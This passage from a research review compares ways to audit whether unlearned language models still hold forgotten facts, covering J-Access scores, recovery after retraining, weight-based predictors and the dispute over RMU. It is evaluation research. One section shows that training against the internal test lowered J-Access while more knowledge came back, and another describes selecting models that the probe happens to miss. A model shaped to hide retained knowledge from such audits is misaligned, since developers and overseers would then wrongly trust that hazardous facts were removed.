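J-Access turns the readout into a score. The auditor asks questions that concern a forgotten author without naming him, for instance about the writer of *Promise by the Seine*. A question counts as a hit if "Basil" or another piece of his name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. Song and colleagues' main version therefore looks for the author's identity. A secondary version also looks for words from the forgotten answer. The auditor discards every question to which the unlearned model replies with one of the target words, then calculates

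J-Access = (hit rate of the unlearned model − hit rate of the reference) / (hit rate of the original − hit rate of the reference),

using the same remaining questions for all three models. If the hit rates are 45%, 10% and 60% for the unlearned model, the reference and the original, J-Access is 35/50 = 0.7. A score of 0 matches the never-taught reference and a score of 1 matches the original.

Song and colleagues audited 398 models unlearned on TOFU's largest forget set. The models came from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common framework for comparing unlearning methods and measures. The table gives results for four of the eight methods.

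| Method | Models above the reference | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 85% | 0.62 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

The difference from the reference was statistically significant for 73% of all the models after correction for the number of tests. The signal did not appear for comparable authors that the models had never seen, and it remained when Song and colleagues recalculated the lens for the unlearned models. It agreed fairly well with activation patching, as models with higher J-Access tended to have lower Unlearning Depth Scores (rank correlation −0.72).

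The medians depend as much on the settings chosen as on the methods. Adding 50 RMU models trained with a very small learning rate would raise RMU's median, even though the method itself had not changed. Scores also varied widely between models unlearned with the same method.

### Predicting recovery

To measure recovery, Song and colleagues retrained a subset of the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on facts about the rest, much as Deeb and Roger did. They counted a fact as revived if the model's reply was poor before retraining and afterwards contained at least half as much of the correct answer as the original model's reply. They also retrained the reference model in the same way and subtracted its share of revived facts from each model's share.

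Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more facts when retrained, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.33 after controlling for differences in forgetting and general ability, and 0.45 among models unlearned with the same method. Among those models, the version of J-Access that also looks for words from the answer had a higher correlation, 0.71. That version is closer to measuring what retraining brings back.

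The correlation with speed was stronger. Song and colleagues counted the retraining steps until the average probability of the held-out answers reached half of its original level, and this count had a rank correlation of −0.70 with J-Access. But a model that has forgotten very little needs few steps because it starts close to that level, and it is also likely to have high J-Access. The correlation does not control for this starting point, so some of it may reflect how much each model had forgotten before retraining.

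A developer mainly needs predictions about models that appear to have forgotten. Among models that passed a lenient version of TOFU's statistical test for forgetting, the correlation between J-Access and revived facts was only 0.18, so one ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. J-Access is therefore better at identifying poor unlearning in a mixed collection of models than at choosing between models that have already passed the usual tests.

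J-Access also did not predict which facts would return after retraining. The version the researchers specified in advance had an AUROC of 0.504, which is no better than chance. The probability the model gave the answer before retraining was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.582. Adding J-Access to a prediction based on output probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.0002.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many of the facts, and that retraining on any of those facts reopens it. This fits the earlier calculation for two facts that share weights, where correcting one also corrects much of the other. If this explanation is right, J-Access measures how thoroughly the shared route is blocked, and details of the retraining determine which facts come back first.

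But perhaps no test could have predicted which facts would return. A single question measures knowledge of a fact noisily, and retraining on the items in a different random order might revive different facts. The researchers could check this by retraining each model several times. If the same facts returned each time, a better test might predict them; if not, an AUROC near 0.5 would be due more to the randomness of retraining than to J-Access.

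### Scoring only the facts that a model does not state

J-Access is meant to measure access without expression, so it excludes questions that the model answers with a target word. This is similar to looking for priming only in words that people failed to recognise, and it raises the same concern about regression to the mean. The model would have stated some of the remaining facts if the question had been worded differently. A high J-Access is therefore good evidence that the model retains information, but weaker evidence that it retains more than repeated questioning would reveal.

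The selection can also bias the score downwards. Suppose a researcher trains a second copy of the original model with a different random seed and performs no unlearning at all. The correct J-Access is 1. The auditor keeps only the questions on which the copy failed to produce the name, and on some of those it failed by bad luck. The internal reading comes from the same attempt, so it probably suffers from the same bad luck. The original model did not have to fail on these questions and may do better on them. If the hit rates are 40% for the copy, 50% for the original and 10% for the reference, the score is

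(40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75.

A quarter of the access appears to be lost, although nobody removed anything. These figures are invented, but a real second copy would show how large the bias is.

Song and colleagues found that most models scored above the reference despite this bias, so their main finding would be an underestimate. The bias is a bigger problem for comparisons between unlearned models, because each is scored on a different set of questions. If a model still states most of the names, only the questions it finds hardest remain, and perhaps very few of them. Scoring the reference and the original on the same questions corrects for the questions' average difficulty, but not for the luck involved in selecting them. An auditor could choose the unstated facts with one set of wordings and measure J-Access with another, or report the score for all the questions alongside the score for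 the selected ones.

### Predictions from changes in the weights

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict recovery from which weights unlearning had changed, without reading any of the model's answers. They reasoned that retraining can alter a weight only if the retraining text activates its input. If a weight's input is active on forgotten text but inactive on retained text, the change unlearning made to that weight should survive retraining on retained text.

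For each weight w, they calculated

importance for forgetting = |w| × (input activity on forget text / input activity on retain text)

and a matching importance for retention with the fraction turned upside down. Their predictor is the similarity between the squared weight changes and the first importance, minus the similarity with the second. In 30 models unlearned on TOFU, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. The difference remained when they left out models made with their own method, which deletes selected weights.

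Most of this success seems to come from separating methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust nearly all of them. Within the second group, the predictor can rank methods incorrectly. Among gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, RMU had the best average value on both model sizes, but models unlearned with it recovered the most knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ranks such methods only coarsely.

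Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how sensitive the loss on forget text is to each weight, and how much unlearning changed that pattern of sensitivity. Across 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned on WMDP, models whose pattern had changed more tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that models whose activations had moved furthest recovered least.

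The apparent conflict comes partly from what counts as recovery. Three of the 11 models had hardly changed and lost almost no accuracy, so they had nothing to regain. Three others had collapsed so badly that retraining restored almost nothing. The five in between regained 6 to 30 percentage points. A gain near zero can therefore mean that unlearning did nothing or that it wrecked the model. To tell which, the auditor needs the model's accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, as well as its performance on unrelated text.

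### Training a model to pass the test

If low J-Access goes with low recovery, a developer might try to lower J-Access directly. Song and colleagues modified an unlearning method to penalize the internal signal and trained three models at each penalty strength.

| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Share of facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
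| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but the share of revived facts rose. The Unlearning Depth Score hardly changed, so the training seems to have altered what the lens could detect without removing more of the facts. The last two rows show models that were not trained to lower J-Access. Song and colleagues used activation patching to class the unlearning in these models as deep or shallow. In these models, low J-Access did go with little recovery.

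The experiment is small, and J-Access was still high, at 0.55, under the strong penalty, which also lowered general ability from 0.53 to 0.47 on TOFU's scale. A damaged model gives more poor answers before retraining, so more facts may be able to count as revived. The result shows that a lower score did not make these models safer, but it does not show that a model can reach a score of 0 with all its knowledge intact. Dingeto came closer to showing that for another test. The model was trained until its recognition signal almost vanished, but it still answered most questions when given its trigger.

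A test can stop being informative even if training doesn't penalise its score. If a developer trains 50 models and releases the one with the lowest J-Access, the choice favours models whose remaining knowledge the lens happens to miss. The developer should test the chosen model in a different way, preferably by retraining it, and should report which tests influenced the choice.

### The conflict over RMU

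Dingeto treats the loss of the recognition signal after RMU as erasure. Kaleem's RMU model relearned quickly even though a probe likewise found no signal, so the absence of a signal is not enough to establish removal. The disagreement is partly over what "erasure" means, since Dingeto's standard leaves open whether retraining would bring the knowledge back. But a developer who reads "erased" may well assume that the weights no longer contain the facts, so it matters whether retraining RMU models restores that knowledge.

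| Study | Facts and model | Internal test after RMU | Retraining after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto | WMDP, Gemma 2 9B | Recognition 0.39; 0.35 for facts never known | Not tested |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B | Sensitivity to forget text changed by 7% | Accuracy rose by 27 points |
| Kaleem | Birth cities, Qwen3-0.6B | Probe 0.50–0.54; logit lens 0.76 | AUROC of gain 0.82 |
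| Chen and colleagues | TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | None | Extraction rose from 0.05 to 0.76 |
| Song and colleagues, shallow | TOFU | J-Access 0.59 | 69.5% of facts revived |
| Song and colleagues, deep | TOFU | J-Access 0.05 | No facts revived |

When the models learned the facts does not explain the conflict. Kaleem tested facts learned in brief fine-tuning, and Dingeto tested facts learned in original training, which might be harder to remove. But the models in Ataee and Triantafillou's study had also learned the WMDP material in original training, and RMU did not remove it. Their figures imply that the original model scored between 55% and 61%, that RMU lowered this to about 30%, and that retraining restored nearly all of the loss. The retraining probably taught little, since it raised the accuracy of the three almost unchanged models by less than one point. Deeb and Roger had found a similar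 result when they retrained RMU models on WMDP.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the amount of knowledge recovered depended heavily on the retraining data. They measured extraction strength, which is how much of an answer a model can complete by itself. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 0.05, slightly below the 0.06 of a reference model that was never taught the facts. Retraining on retained facts alone raised the score only to 0.12, and retraining on the forgotten facts alone raised it to 0.14. Retraining on both raised it to 0.76, but raised the reference model's score only to 0.08. An auditor who had retrained the model only on retained facts might have concluded that almost none of the forgotten knowledge remained.

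Question format probably explains some of the differences. Dingeto's method looks for a signal that correct options share at their last token. RMU could destroy that signal but leave the content of the answers intact, which would fit Reisizadeh and colleagues' finding that an RMU model leaked more in free text than its multiple-choice score suggested. The layer being tested matters too, because little readable information remains after the layer that RMU scrambles. J-Access and Kaleem's logit lens both take the best reading from a range of layers, and both found traces in RMU models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports the same combination as Kaleem for two methods related to RMU: the logit lens failed to find the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few related examples restored it completely. Unrelated examples did not.

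The most important difference is the strength of the unlearning. RMU has several settings, and Ataee and Triantafillou found that it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, a modest effect on two Llama models and a broader one on Zephyr. Song and colleagues' deep and shallow RMU models had Unlearning Depth Scores of 0.99 and 0.17, close to opposite ends of the scale. The deep models are the strongest evidence of removal, because the internal signal was almost gone, activation patching gave the same result, and retraining did not bring the knowledge back. However, Song and colleagues don't report these models' general ability, and in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, collapsed models also recovered almost nothing. Teaching the deep models some new facts would show whether they could still learn.

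On present evidence, an internal test that finds nothing in an RMU model is only weak evidence that the facts have been removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe finds nothing in 95% of models from which RMU has removed the facts and in 80% of models where RMU has only disrupted access to them. The second figure must be high if RMU disrupts the activations that the probe reads. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of removal by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of removal rises from 50% to only 54%.

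Retraining Dingeto's Gemma model on some of the forgotten cybersecurity questions could resolve the dispute, if accuracy and recognition were then measured on other forgotten questions that share no content with them. If both returned, that would mean RMU had only blocked access to the facts. If neither returned but the model learned new material normally, Dingeto's reading would be much better supported.
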